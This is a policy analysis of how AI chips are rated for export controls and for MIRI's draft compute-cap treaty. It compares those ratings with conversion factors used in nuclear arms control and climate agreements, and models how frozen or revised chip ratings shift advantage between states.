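Here R includes only additions and multiplications of numbers at least 64 bits long. W is 0.9 for a vector processor and 0.3 for any other. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT), and the main control threshold was 0.75 WT.

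The weights make APP close to a fixed rating of delivered throughput. Regulators based the 0.9 weight on the share of peak that vector machines reached in applications important to the regulators, and the 0.3 weight on a rough comparison between vector machines and other machines. W therefore replaces utilization, u, in the product P × u, but has one fixed value for each class of processors.

*A Practitioner's Guide to Adjusted Peak Performance* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2006) lists a Cray X1E vector processor with a peak of about 18 billion operations per second and an AMD Opteron with a peak of 5.2 billion. The Cray's peak was about 3.5 times the Opteron's, but the Adjusted Peak Performance weights raised that ratio to about 10. The guide acknowledges that better compilers and tuning can double an application's speed. If tuning had doubled the Opteron's typical utilization, the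 true ratio would have fallen to about 5, but exporters would still have had to use 10.

APP also depended on the network, which determined whether exporters added up all the processors or only those in a single machine. In the guide's examples, 1,024 Opteron processors joined by Cray's own network score 1.6 WT, about twice the threshold. The same number in four-processor machines on ordinary Ethernet scores 0.006 WT, because only the four processors in one machine count.

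### Why regulators chose calculated scores

According to the guide, a rating for export control has to be "easy to complete, independent of software, subject to governmental audit" and must produce one number for each computer. Exporters could usually calculate APP from published specifications without running a benchmark. The guide acknowledges that no simple formula of this kind can account for software tuning, and it describes the result as a "not to exceed" value.

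In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security rejected all the other measures proposed since 1999, which ranged from counting processors to formulas that included memory or interconnect bandwidth. It found them hard to define or said they required even more confidential data than CTP. The Defense and Energy Departments reviewed benchmark tests in 2004, and officials drew on such results when they set the weights and the threshold, but exporters did not have to test each product.

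These reasons apply only partly to an agreement between states. An export official makes one decision, when the computer ships, and has little need to know how fast it will run three years later. Parties to a cap on computing power would count the same installed chips for years, so they would have more reason to care about later changes in speed. They would also have more reason to want a rating that each side can audit, since neither would trust the other's benchmarks.

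Regulators provided for one kind of later upgrade. Some manufacturers sold computers with part of their capacity locked and released it for an extra fee. In its guide, the Bureau of Industry and Security told exporters to score the machine as shipped and to recalculate the score if the manufacturer later raised its performance. The guide has no procedure for recalculating a score after a compiler improvement, which doesn't change how much of the hardware the owner may use.

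FPGAs, chips whose circuits the user configures after purchase, were harder to rate. They have no fixed peak for 64-bit arithmetic, so the guide predicted that even their theoretical score would depend on the manufacturer's experience in compiling software for them.

### Total processing performance

The bureau introduced controls on AI chips in October 2022. It multiplied a chip's operations per second by the length of the numbers and set a separate limit on interconnect bandwidth. A year later, it replaced the first measure with total processing performance (TPP), according to the law firm Baker McKenzie, and dropped the second, according to the National Law Review. One commenter had complained that only a small group of experts could understand the 2022 rule. The bureau disagreed but simplified the calculation anyway, as it explains in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation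 of Additional Export Controls* (2023):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions. Each operation combines one multiplication and one addition, so 2 × MacTOPS usually equals the TOPS or TFLOP/s figure on a data sheet. The bit length is the size, in bits, of the numbers the chip multiplies. Exporters must use the highest rate the manufacturer claims, and if the chip handles several number formats, they must use the format that gives the highest score. They may leave out the inflated figures that vendors publish for sparse matrices.

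The H100 is rated at 989.5 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and multiplying that by the bit length of 16 gives a TPP of 15,832. The TPP is the same in 8-bit arithmetic because the chip does twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long.

Huawei's Ascend 910C is harder to score because accounts of its specifications differ. According to CSET, Huawei's documents first listed 50 cores for the best version, twice as many as the 910B, and later only 24. In many later descriptions, however, the 910C has two 910B-class dies in one package, which would bring it close to the original 50-core plan. The table shows both possibilities.

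| Chip | Peak, 16-bit | TPP | H100 equivalents by peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 989.5 TFLOP/s | 15,832 | 1.00 |
| Ascend 910C, if it matches the best 910B | About 400 TFLOP/s | About 6,400 | 0.40 |
| Ascend 910C, if it doubles the best 910B | About 800 TFLOP/s | About 12,800 | 0.81 |

Rating chips by peak specification avoids disputes over software, but the parties could still disagree about what the hardware is. They would have to specify whether "one chip" means a die or a package, and inspectors would have to check which version of a chip they were inspecting.

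A chip needs a license for export to China and some other countries if its total processing performance (TPP) is 4,800 or more. Some chips with lower scores also need one if their performance density (TPP divided by processor area) is high enough. According to Baker McKenzie, the Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to stop buyers from using many small chips in place of one restricted chip.

TPP is nearly independent of software. Huawei left the vector units out of the peak figure for its original Ascend 910, and CSET suggests this was probably because machine-learning software couldn't use them. Counting them would have raised the chip's TPP from 5,120 to 5,440. If Huawei had opened those units to programmers in a software update and revised its data sheet, the score of the installed chips could have risen by about 6%. Engineers have measured much larger gains in delivered throughput on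 Ascend.

### Chip sales to China under the January 2026 rule

In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy of presuming that it would deny license applications to sell advanced chips to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the bureau reviews applications case by case if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exporters still need a license.

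The bureau names Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as chips that qualify. Introl's *BIS Reverses Course* puts the H200's TPP at 15,832, the same as the H100's, and its memory bandwidth at 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X is closer to both limits, with a TPP of 20,800 and a bandwidth of 6,000 gigabytes per second.

The rule also limits quantity. For each product, the total TPP an exporter sends to China may be at most half the total it has shipped to customers in the United States. Because every unit of a product has the same TPP, this allows one chip for China for every two shipped to US customers. The bureau therefore didn't have to decide how many H200s equal an MI325X, as it would have with a single cap covering different chips.

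Exporters must have an independent US laboratory confirm the specifications, and the laboratory may test a sample from each batch. A peak is hard to confirm by running programs, because a result below the declared peak may only mean that the software was poor. A result above it would prove the declaration false. A careful laboratory would also check the number of active cores and the clock speed, from which it can calculate the peak.

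The applicant must also explain any change in a model's specifications since its launch. That would alert regulators to a revised data sheet, but new kernels wouldn't count as a change in specifications. When the bureau announced the rule, Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler said that export controls "should evolve with changes in technology" (Bureau of Industry and Security). Regulators have moved thresholds and, more rarely, replaced the formula, but none of these rules provides for rescoring a chip because its software has improved.

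### H100 equivalents in MIRI's draft agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, also uses the peak-based method in a draft treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's Technical Governance Team, defines one H100 equivalent as 989 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or a TPP of 15,824. The small difference from 15,832 comes from rounding the peak. The TFLOP/s and TPP definitions usually agree, but they would diverge for a chip that more than doubles its speed each time the bit length is halved, and the parties would then have to choose one.

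The draft would prohibit anyone from keeping a cluster of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside a monitored facility. The drafters call this a limit on "effective" computing capacity, but they calculate that capacity by adding up the chips' TPP, without accounting for software. They chose operations per second because they consider it the most relevant measure across different chip designs, and they consider memory and other features less important overall.

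The draft agreement also limits memory, to prevent people from splitting a forbidden training run among many small clusters. An unmonitored cluster may have no more memory than 16 H100s, or 1,280 gigabytes. For Ascend chips, this limit would be stricter than the one on computing. An owner could keep 39 of the best 910B chips under the limit on peak throughput, but only 20 under the memory limit, because each chip has 64 gigabytes. Under the memory limit, a 910B would in effect count as 0.8 of an H100 instead of 0.4.

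The limit of 16 H100 equivalents is meant to make an illegal training run too slow to be practical. The draft would forbid new training runs above 10²⁴ operations and additional training of existing models above 10²³, and would require approval for any run above 10²². The table shows how long 16 H100 equivalents would take to reach each limit, first at peak throughput and then at 40% utilization.

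| Limit | At peak | At 40% utilization |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² operations | 7 days | 18 days |
| 10²³ operations | 73 days | 6 months |
| 10²⁴ operations | 2 years | 5 years |

Peak throughput is a sensible basis for this purpose. Better software could shorten the five-year run, but not to less than two years in 16-bit arithmetic. With 8-bit numbers, the chips could do twice as many operations per second and reach the limit in half the time. Inspectors don't need to know how good the hidden software is, because they already assume the chips run at peak throughput. But under a cap meant to keep two states roughly equal, overestimating one side's chips would leave that side with less computing power.

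The drafters' main worry about software is algorithms that need less arithmetic. They cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about five after one year and to less than one after three. They propose to restrict research and allow the thresholds to change, while each chip's rating stays the same.

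The draft could also slow the tuning that raises utilization. Its definition of the methods used to create frontier models includes parallelism strategies, the ways of dividing a model among chips that gave the Pangu and Shenzhen teams some of their largest gains. The draft would allow training runs above 10²² operations to use only techniques on an approved list. If the list followed that definition, a developer would need permission to use a new parallelism strategy in a large run, and the treaty's technical body would know about the strategy.

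That technical body could propose changes to definitions, including the definition of an H100 equivalent. The United States and China would initially be the only members of the executive council overseeing it, and either could veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds or the permitted cluster size, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

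Lowering the cluster limit from 16 H100 equivalents to 12 would not correct the ratio between two chips, because owners of Ascend and Nvidia chips would lose the same proportion. Only a new definition could make an Ascend chip count for more relative to an H100, and the draft's emergency powers don't cover definitions. The draft also sets no schedule for reviewing definitions and no measurement that would trigger a review. The drafters describe their numbers as guesses and expect much of the detail to move into annexes, where negotiators could add a rule for reviews.

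### How far peak ratings are from delivered throughput

If two parties convert chips by peak, the error depends only on the difference in utilization:

peak ratio / delivered ratio = u_N / u_H

H is the Huawei chip and N is the Nvidia chip. A result of 2 means that the peak ratings overstate the Huawei chip's delivered throughput, relative to the Nvidia chip's, by a factor of two.

In the matched training tests by He and colleagues, a peak rating would have overstated the Ascend 910 by 21% with the existing frameworks and by 9% with the ones that AI agents wrote. The error could be much greater on larger models. If an H100 reached 40% of its peak on a model like Pangu Ultra MoE, a peak rating would have overstated the Ascend chips relative to the H100 by a factor of 2.1 before the Pangu team's tuning and 1.3 afterward.

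Peak ratings can also understate a chip's relative throughput. By peak specification, six Ascend 950DTs would equal one Blackwell chip, but by DeepSeek's prefill figures, three could do the same work if the two systems handled similar traffic.

Defenders of peak ratings can reply that a rating should reflect what a chip may eventually do. They can argue that a state with immature software already owns the hardware's full potential, so it is prudent to count that potential from the start. As the software improves, the chip's throughput would move closer to its rating, as it did in the tests by He and colleagues.

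This argument works if the two chips eventually reach the same utilization, even if that is below 100%. If both level off at 50%, the ratio of their delivered throughputs equals the ratio of their peaks. The argument fails if the hardware itself limits one chip to a lower utilization than the other.

Memory bandwidth is the clearest case. A chip can't calculate faster than its data arrives, so on a given task its throughput is limited to:

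highest possible throughput = the smaller of P and B × I

B is memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of operations the chip does for each byte it reads. When a chip produces answers for many users at the same time, it reads each part of the model once and uses it for all of them. With 16-bit numbers, I is roughly the number of those users. This estimate ignores the data the chip stores for each conversation.

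Two versions of the 910B show how peak ratings can misstate relative throughput. CSET lists the 910B3 at 313 TFLOP/s with memory bandwidth of 1,600 gigabytes per second, and the 910B4 at 280 TFLOP/s with 800. The 910B4 has 89% of the 910B3's peak, but with 50 simultaneous users, memory bandwidth limits it to 40 TFLOP/s, half the 910B3's 80. It would need about 350 simultaneous users before its peak became the limit. Software that predicts several tokens at once can raise throughput on both chips, but the ratio stays at one half as long as memory bandwidth limits both.

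The network between chips can have a similar effect. Nvidia chips of the same generation have similar peak ratings, but at some service speeds those in the 72-chip GB200 rack performed much better than those in eight-chip B200 servers. Software can reduce the time chips spend waiting by moving data while they calculate, but it can't make the links faster.

Chips can also fall short of their potential throughput because nobody finishes the software for them. Vendors tend to concentrate on their newest chips, as AMD and Huawei appear to have done. A state that still owned many older chips would have their full peak rating counted against the cap without ever getting the throughput that finished software would allow.

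The January 2026 rule and MIRI's draft both set a limit on memory alongside the one on operations. Inspectors can read memory size and bandwidth from the hardware, as they can the peak, so software updates don't affect either limit. But parties that wanted to trade computing power, or to add up different chips under one cap, would still have to decide how much memory is worth in operations per second, which depends on the work the chips do.

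## Arms control and climate treaties that fixed or revised their conversion factors

Diplomats have had to count unlike things in one unit before. In nuclear arms control, they agreed how many warheads to count for each type of missile or bomber. In climate agreements, they agreed how many tonnes of carbon dioxide to count for each tonne of another gas. They fixed some of these numbers for the life of a treaty and revised others under set rules.

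### Attributed warheads under START I

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, START I, in July 1991. It limited each side to 6,000 warheads on long-range missiles and heavy bombers. The parties calculated each side's total by adding up the number of warheads attributed to each missile and bomber, not by counting the warheads themselves. The official US explanation, *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, calls a warhead under the treaty a "unit of account", as distinct from a physical object.

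For missile types already in service, the parties listed the number of warheads per missile in a memorandum attached to the treaty. They had agreed on nearly all of these numbers at a summit in December 1987. Every missile of a type counted as carrying the listed number, even if it carried fewer, and neither side could deploy a missile with more. Each deployed launcher also counted as loaded, so a party could not lower its total by claiming that a silo was empty.

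A missile type developed later would count as the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test. A government could have exploited this rule by testing a large missile with only a few warheads. The negotiators therefore set a minimum, which applied unless the missile had a fundamentally new front section:

minimum number of warheads = (40% of throw-weight) / (weight of the lightest warhead tested), rounded down

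Throw-weight is roughly the payload a missile can deliver, and the counting rule assumed that 40% of it went to warheads. In the official example, a missile has a throw-weight of 1,100 kilograms and a lightest warhead of 100 kilograms. Dividing 40% of the throw-weight by the warhead's weight gives 4.4, so the missile would count as carrying at least four warheads. Modern missiles used about half their throw-weight for warheads, but some Soviet designs were less efficient, and the Soviet Union insisted on 40% to avoid an overcount. A chip's owner could also get a low rating by running the test with poor software.

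The warhead numbers assigned to bombers were further from their actual loads. The US State Department's text of the *START Treaty* sets different values for US and Soviet bombers carrying long-range nuclear cruise missiles.

| | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Warheads counted per bomber | 10 | 8 |
| Most cruise missiles allowed per bomber | 20 | 16 |
| Bombers that could count at this rate | 150 | 180 |
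| Warheads that could go uncounted | 1,500 | 1,440 |

The Soviet number was lower because Soviet bombers carried fewer cruise missiles. Each bomber beyond the first 150 American or 180 Soviet ones counted as the maximum number of cruise missiles that its type and variant carried. For an American B-52H this was 20, so the 151st bomber could count twice as much as the 150th. The United States accepted this limit on the discount to ease Soviet concerns about undercounting.

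All other nuclear bombers counted as one warhead each, however many bombs and short-range missiles they carried. The Washington Post reported that a B-1 or B-52 could carry up to 24 weapons.

### What the fixed numbers saved, and who gained

With a fixed number of warheads assigned to each bomber, the parties did not have to count weapons at bomber bases. Satellites can track bombers but not the warheads stored near them, as the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation points out. Under START I, a new bomber entered the count when its finished airframe left the assembly building, and nobody had to count its cruise missiles. For missiles, inspectors only had to check that none carried more warheads than its fixed number, and did not need a record of how many each one held.

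On paper, the two sides gained about equally from the discount on cruise-missile bombers. The rule for other bombers probably favored the United States, which was then planning to buy 75 B-2s. Reischauer (1991), the director of the Congressional Budget Office, told the Senate that the United States could keep more than 10,000 strategic warheads under the 6,000 limit, because the treaty exempted some weapons on bombers and other platforms.

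His office expected the US strategic arsenal to shrink by 19%, from about 12,900 warheads to about 10,500. Measured in the treaty's units, the required cut was 43%, from 10,563 warheads to 6,000. Much of the difference came from replacing weapons that the treaty counted in full with weapons that it counted only in part. A fixed conversion factor can therefore become less accurate even if no bomber changes, because the owner has a reason to hold more of whatever the treaty undercounts.

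### Lowering a missile's number

START I also allowed a party to reduce the number of warheads attributed to a missile type already in service, which was known as downloading. A party could subtract up to 1,250 warheads from its total this way at any one time. The United States could download its Minuteman III and two other types. Reductions on those two were limited to four warheads per missile and 500 across both types.

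To get credit for removing more than two warheads from a missile, a party had to destroy the platform that held them and install a new one. For the Minuteman III, it had to do this after any reduction. Land-based missiles of the same type with different warhead numbers could not share a base, so that inspectors would know which number applied. If a party cut a land-based type other than the Minuteman III to six warheads, it could not deploy a new land-based type with more than six.

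At the 1987 summit, the parties agreed to count the Soviet SS-N-18 submarine missile as carrying seven warheads. In late 1990, before the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union announced that it had reduced every SS-N-18 to three warheads and destroyed the seven-warhead platforms. The parties listed the missile at three, but the four warheads removed from each one counted against the Soviet allowance of 1,250 removed warheads.

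Under these rules, a party could lower a missile's number but not raise it. The rules also relied on some trust, because the treaty did not define what a party had to destroy when it replaced a platform and included no measures to verify the destruction.

### Actual counts under New START

Under the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which followed START I, the United States and Russia each used its own method to decide which warheads counted. The United States counted weapons stored at its bomber bases. It then moved many bombs and cruise missiles from the bases to central storage, according to Kristensen (2010), a nuclear-weapons analyst. This lowered the count, although the weapons still existed.

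New START, signed in 2010, set the same rules for both parties and limited each to 1,550 deployed warheads. For missiles, it replaced the attributed numbers with the number of warheads actually on board, as the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents* explains. A launcher counted as deployed only if it contained a missile, according to the State Department's *Deployed and Non-Deployed Launchers*. A party that removed a missile for maintenance had to notify the other within five days. Each party could make ten inspections a year to count the warheads on deployed missiles.

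Each nuclear bomber still counted as a fixed number of weapons, which was now one. Counting the weapons actually on board would have given zero, because neither side kept its bombers loaded with nuclear weapons from day to day. The official analysis describes one as a balance between zero and the many weapons stored nearby. Its other reason for the low number is that bombers are too slow for a first strike. The number therefore depended partly on a judgment about which weapons were less dangerous, which better measurement could not have settled.

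According to Kristensen, US officials gave a more practical explanation. They said the United States wanted to count the real weapons, but Russia would not accept inspections of its storage bunkers. Kristensen asks why, if the parties needed an arbitrary number, they chose one weapon per aircraft instead of 10 or 12, which would have been closer to what the aircraft carried.

Kristensen estimates that, for the forces of 2010, the bomber rule left out about 450 of 2,100 US warheads (21%) and about 860 of 2,600 Russian warheads (33%), so Russia gained more from this rule at the time. The United States benefited from the missile rule, which did not count empty places for warheads. Many US missiles had empty places, while Russia's were nearly full, so in a crisis the United States could have added far more warheads from storage. Separate limits on missiles, launchers and bombers restricted this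 advantage but left much of it in place.

The size of the undercount also depends on whether one counts the weapons at the bases or the most the aircraft could carry. The Los Alamos Study Group, an American advocacy group, cites Congressional Budget Office figures of up to 43 B-52Hs with 20 warheads each and up to 20 B-2s with 16 each. Fully loaded, those 63 aircraft would carry 1,180 warheads but count as 63. Critics also complained that Russia's warheads would be undercounted. The Heritage Foundation's *An Independent Assessment of New START* cites a Russian news agency's report that Russia could keep 2,100 warheads under the 1,550 limit.

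Although the numbers were inaccurate, both parties met New START's limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2018). Who gains from a treaty also depends on more than its counting rules. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that strategic arms control after the Cold War supported US military primacy.

For missiles, the change from START I to New START resembles a switch from peak to delivered throughput. START I generally counted the warheads a missile could carry, much as US export controls use a chip's peak specifications. New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, which was more accurate on the day of an inspection but left out any that could be added later.

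### Methane's changing conversion factor

Climate agreements convert emissions of other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide equivalents using each gas's global warming potential. That potential is the warming effect of one tonne of the gas over a set period, usually 100 years, divided by the effect of one tonne of carbon dioxide. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations scientific body, publishes new estimates every several years, and governments decide when to adopt them.

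Governments have used three conversion factors for methane in successive reporting rules. The table applies each to a country that emits 10 million tonnes of methane a year.

| Reporting rules | Methane's factor | Reported emissions (million tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 2008–2012 | 21 | 210 | – |
| Kyoto Protocol, 2013–2020 | 25 | 250 | +19% |
| Paris Agreement | 28 | 280 | +12% |

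The first revision added 40 million tonnes to this country's reported emissions and the second added 30 million, although the amount of methane it released did not change. Scientists had improved their estimates of how long methane stays in the air and how it affects other gases, such as ozone. Because the factor compares methane with carbon dioxide, it also changes when scientists revise their estimates for carbon dioxide, much as an Ascend chip's conversion ratio changes when Nvidia improves its software.

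### Restating targets and base years

A country could have missed a binding emissions target only because a conversion factor rose. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty that set such targets for industrialized countries, prevented this by letting its parties revise the factors only for commitment periods adopted after the revision. The IPCC published a value of 25 for methane in 2007, before the first period began, but countries used 21 until that period ended.

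For the second period, countries recalculated their base-year emissions with the new factor. Kyoto targets were percentages of emissions in a base year, usually 1990, so permitted emissions rose along with reported emissions.

Suppose a country emitted 300 million tonnes of carbon dioxide and 10 million tonnes of methane in its base year and has to cut the total by 10%. The table compares three ways to cut exactly 10% if a tonne of methane counts as 25 tonnes of carbon dioxide, and shows what happens to each if the factor changes to 28. Its figures are in millions of tonnes of CO₂ equivalent.

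| | Factor of 25 | Factor of 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Base-year emissions | 550 | 580 |
| Target | 495 | 522 |
| Emissions after cutting both gases by 10% | 495 | 522 |
| Emissions after cutting only carbon dioxide | 495 | 525 |
| Emissions after cutting only methane | 495 | 518 |

If the target had stayed at 495, a country that cut both gases equally and reported its emissions with the new factor would have been 27 million tonnes over. Restating the base year removes the whole excess, but only if the mix of gases stays the same. A country that cut only carbon dioxide would still miss its target by 3 million tonnes, because methane now makes up more of its total. Kyoto's rule on timing protected every country during a period, whatever its mix.

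The Kyoto Protocol's conversion factor for methane changed between its first and second commitment periods. Capturing a million tonnes of methane counted as 21 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in the first period and 25 million in the second. Under an agreement to trade computing power, the same chip would likewise count for a different amount whenever the parties revised its rating.

Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets. The reporting rules require a conversion factor of 28 for methane and a consistent series of emissions, so countries recalculate earlier years too. A target set as a percentage of base-year emissions changes with the recalculation, but a country that promised a fixed number of tonnes has to restate its target or explain which factor it used.

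### The Kigali Amendment

The Kigali Amendment of 2016, by contrast, keeps its conversion factors fixed until the parties vote to change them. It extends the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protects the ozone layer, to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), a group of gases used mainly for cooling. Its annexes list a warming potential for each gas, such as 1,430 for HFC-134a, a common refrigerant.

After a scientific assessment, the parties may decide to adjust the values in the annexes, but a new IPCC estimate does not change them automatically. The treaty secretariat must circulate any proposed adjustment at least six months before the meeting that considers it. The parties first seek consensus. If that fails, they can adopt the change by a two-thirds majority that includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. The decision binds every party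 without ratification, normally six months after official notice.

HFC-134a shows one advantage of waiting to revise a conversion factor. The IPCC's next assessment lowered its estimate of the gas's global warming potential to 1,300, and the one after that raised it to about 1,530. Parties that followed every revision would have cut the factor by 9% and then raised it by 18%, while companies were planning which refrigerants to make.

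The Kigali Amendment's limits are percentages of a baseline, which the parties also express in CO₂ equivalent. Developed countries must generally cut their HFC consumption to 15% of the baseline by 2036. If the parties changed a gas's global warming potential, they would presumably apply the new value to the baseline as well, but a country that had changed its mix of gases could still find its limit easier or harder to meet.

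### Where the analogy with chips holds and fails

The parties to a chip agreement could handle a conversion factor the way methane's was handled, revising it only between commitment periods and restating the baseline when they did. The timing rule would work as well for chips as for methane, because owners would know their limit and how many years it would last. Restating the baseline would have a different effect for chips than for methane.

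When the IPCC revises methane's conversion factor, it corrects an estimate. The correction doesn't change the effect of a tonne of methane released in 1990, so it makes sense to recalculate emissions for that year. A software update, by contrast, changes how much computing a chip delivers. Suppose China's cap is 20,000 H100 equivalents and it holds 100,000 Ascend chips, each rated at one fifth of an H100. If an update raises each chip to three tenths, its stock becomes 30,000 H100 equivalents. Raising the cap to 30,000 would keep China in compliance, but it would also permit a real 50% increase in its computing power.

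Restating the cap would be fair if the chips could already do three tenths of an H100's work at signing and the original test missed it. Inspectors could find it hard to tell this case from one in which software improved after signing, because a better-run test and better software both produce a higher number.

A chip's throughput is more like the number of warheads on a missile than like methane's warming potential, which no government can change. Each party controls how many warheads its missiles carry and can hide the number. START I's negotiators dealt with this by making the number of warheads counted for each missile a legal maximum. A chip agreement could hardly do the same, because it would have to forbid owners to run their chips faster than the rating. Violations would also be harder to detect, since inspectors could find an added warhead, but an owner can install new software on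 thousands of chips without any visible change.

The possible error is also larger for chips. Under START I, a bomber with cruise missiles could carry at most twice the number of warheads attributed to it, so each side could calculate the worst case before it signed. Peak throughput sets a similar limit on software gains, but a chip rated at 20% utilization could in theory deliver five times its rating. The rule that counted other bombers as one warhead each allowed a more than fivefold undercount, and the parties accepted it partly because they considered bombers less threatening. There is no obvious equivalent reason to discount one country's chips.

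Climate negotiators also had a scientific body that all of them recognized and that had no commercial stake in methane. The best measurements of chips come largely from vendors or from benchmarks that vendors help to tune. Chip throughput can also change faster. Methane's conversion factor rose by a third between the IPCC assessments of 1995 and 2013, while a single firmware fix raised the throughput of Ascend chips by nearly as much on one group of models.

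## Which side gains from frozen and from revised ratings

When an agreement caps each side's computing power, a frozen rating benefits the side whose software improves faster after signing, usually the one whose software was less mature at the start. The other side can benefit instead if the parties also use ratings to pay for surrendered chips, or if the side with mature software brings in a new generation of chips.

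### A cap with assumed numbers

In this example, two imaginary states, N and H, keep their hardware unchanged, and all figures are assumed. N's chip has a peak of 1,000 TFLOP/s, and its utilization rises from 40% at signature to 44% three years later. H's chip has a peak of 800 TFLOP/s, and its utilization rises from 20% to 34% over the same period.

| | At signature | After three years |
|---|---|---|
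| N's chip, delivered throughput | 400 TFLOP/s | 440 TFLOP/s |
| H's chip, delivered throughput | 160 TFLOP/s | 272 TFLOP/s |
| Conversion ratio, H to N | 0.40 | 0.618 |

Each side may hold 1,000,000 N-equivalents. An N chip counts as 1 N-equivalent and an H chip as 0.40, so N may hold 1,000,000 chips and H may hold 2,500,000. At signature, each fleet delivers 400 exaFLOP/s (an exaFLOP/s is a million TFLOP/s).

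If the parties freeze the rating, H keeps all 2,500,000 chips. After three years, its fleet delivers 680 exaFLOP/s and N's delivers 440, so H has 1.545 times as much computing power as N, although both are exactly at the cap.

If the parties re-rate the chips after three years, each H chip counts as 0.618 of an N chip. H may keep only about 1,618,000 chips and must retire or idle about 882,000, more than a third of its fleet. The remaining chips deliver 440 exaFLOP/s, the same as N's fleet. H's total is 10% higher than at signature, but only because N's software improved by 10%. H's own 70% improvement lets it deliver that total with fewer chips and less electricity but does not raise it.

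When the agreement is signed, a data center with 25,000 H chips counts the same as one with 10,000 N chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that training DeepSeek-R1 took 4 × 10²⁴ operations. Either data center could finish a run of that size in 11.6 days. Three years later, the N chips would need 10.5 days and the H chips 6.8, but under a freeze the two data centers would still count the same.

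Periodic re-rating would still leave H ahead between measurements. If utilization rises linearly and the parties re-rate every year, H's fleet would be 19% ahead of N's just before the first re-rating, 15% ahead before the second and 12% before the third. H would have to remove about 405,000 chips after the first year, 276,000 after the second and 200,000 after the third.

### The general result

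The same calculation works for any starting values. Let C be the cap in N-equivalents, d the delivered throughput of one chip, and r the conversion ratio, d_H / d_N. N holds C chips and H holds C / r(0), where 0 is the date of signature. At a later time t:

H's total / N's total = (C / r(0) × d_H(t)) / (C × d_N(t)) = r(t) / r(0) = g_H / g_N

As in the comparison of AMD and Nvidia chips, g is the factor by which a chip's throughput has risen, here since signing. In the example, g_H is 1.7 and g_N is 1.1, so g_H/g_N is 1.545. The size of the cap and the chips' peaks cancel out.

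Utilization at signature roughly indicates how far a freeze could eventually favor H. If both chips end up at the same utilization, g_H / g_N equals N's utilization at signature divided by H's. For example, if N starts at 40% and H at 20%, H would end up with twice N's computing power.

This result assumes that both sides fill their caps. If H can make or buy only 1,500,000 chips, it stays below the re-rated limit of 1,618,000, so the choice of rule does not affect it. Its fleet would deliver 408 exaFLOP/s after three years, 7% less than N's. With 2,000,000 chips, H's fleet would deliver 24% more than N's under a freeze, and H would have to remove about 382,000 chips under re-rating. A government that expects a shortage of chips therefore has less reason to contest the choice of rule.

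The gains must also be averages across each side's whole fleet. If only half of H's chips received the better software, H's average gain would be 1.35 and its lead under a freeze would fall from 55% to 23%.

### Credits and import allowances

A low frozen rating hurts H if the parties use it to decide what H receives for giving up chips. Suppose H may exchange its chips for N's at the frozen ratio, which gives it 40,000 N chips for 100,000 of its own. At signing this is an even trade, because both groups deliver 16 exaFLOP/s. Three years later, H's 100,000 chips do the work of 61,800 N chips, but H still receives 40,000.

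Re-rating would correct the exchange rate only for chips that H surrenders later. If H makes the exchange on the day the agreement is signed, it gives up chips that would have delivered 27.2 exaFLOP/s after three years and receives chips that will deliver 17.6. To make up the difference, the agreement would have to provide for further compensation as H's software improved, even though the surrendered chips might no longer exist.

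Either rule can give H the larger import allowance, depending on how the allowance is set. If H earns the right to import by surrendering chips, the lower frozen rating hurts it in the same way. If the allowance is instead the room left under H's cap, the lower rating helps it. At the frozen ratio, H's 1,500,000 chips use up 600,000 N-equivalents of a 1,000,000 cap, so H may import 400,000 N chips. At the revised ratio, the same chips use up about 927,000, so H may import only about 73,000.

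Because of these opposite effects, H may not benefit from correcting a test it thinks was unfair. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* argues that the InferenceX test favored Nvidia over Ascend chips in several ways, including faster settings, shorter prompts and software optimized for Nvidia hardware. A government in H's position could use this argument to demand more credit for its chips, but under a cap, a higher rating would reduce the number of chips it may hold.

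An agreement might use the same ratio for both purposes. H would then gain from the freeze on the chips it keeps and lose on those it surrenders. In the example, the freeze adds 240 exaFLOP/s to a full fleet of 2,500,000 chips after three years. H would lose 9.6 exaFLOP/s by exchanging 100,000 of those chips at the frozen ratio. The losses would cancel the gain only if H exchanged its entire fleet, so H would still want the freeze if it planned to keep any chips.

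### A new generation of chips

N's software may be mature for the chips it has at signature but not for the ones it buys next. Suppose that soon after signature, N replaces its whole fleet with a new chip with a peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. At first, utilization is 20%, so each chip delivers 500 TFLOP/s and the parties count it as 1.25 N-equivalents. N is then allowed to hold 800,000 of the new chips.

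If utilization on the new chip doubles to 40% over the next three years, N's fleet delivers 800 exaFLOP/s, while H's still delivers 680. The freeze now favors N, because H has 0.85 times N's computing power. The general formula gives the same ratio, 1.7 for H divided by 2.0 for N, if each gain is measured from the day the parties fix that chip's rating. Under re-rating, N would have to give up roughly half of its new chips, a deeper cut than H's.

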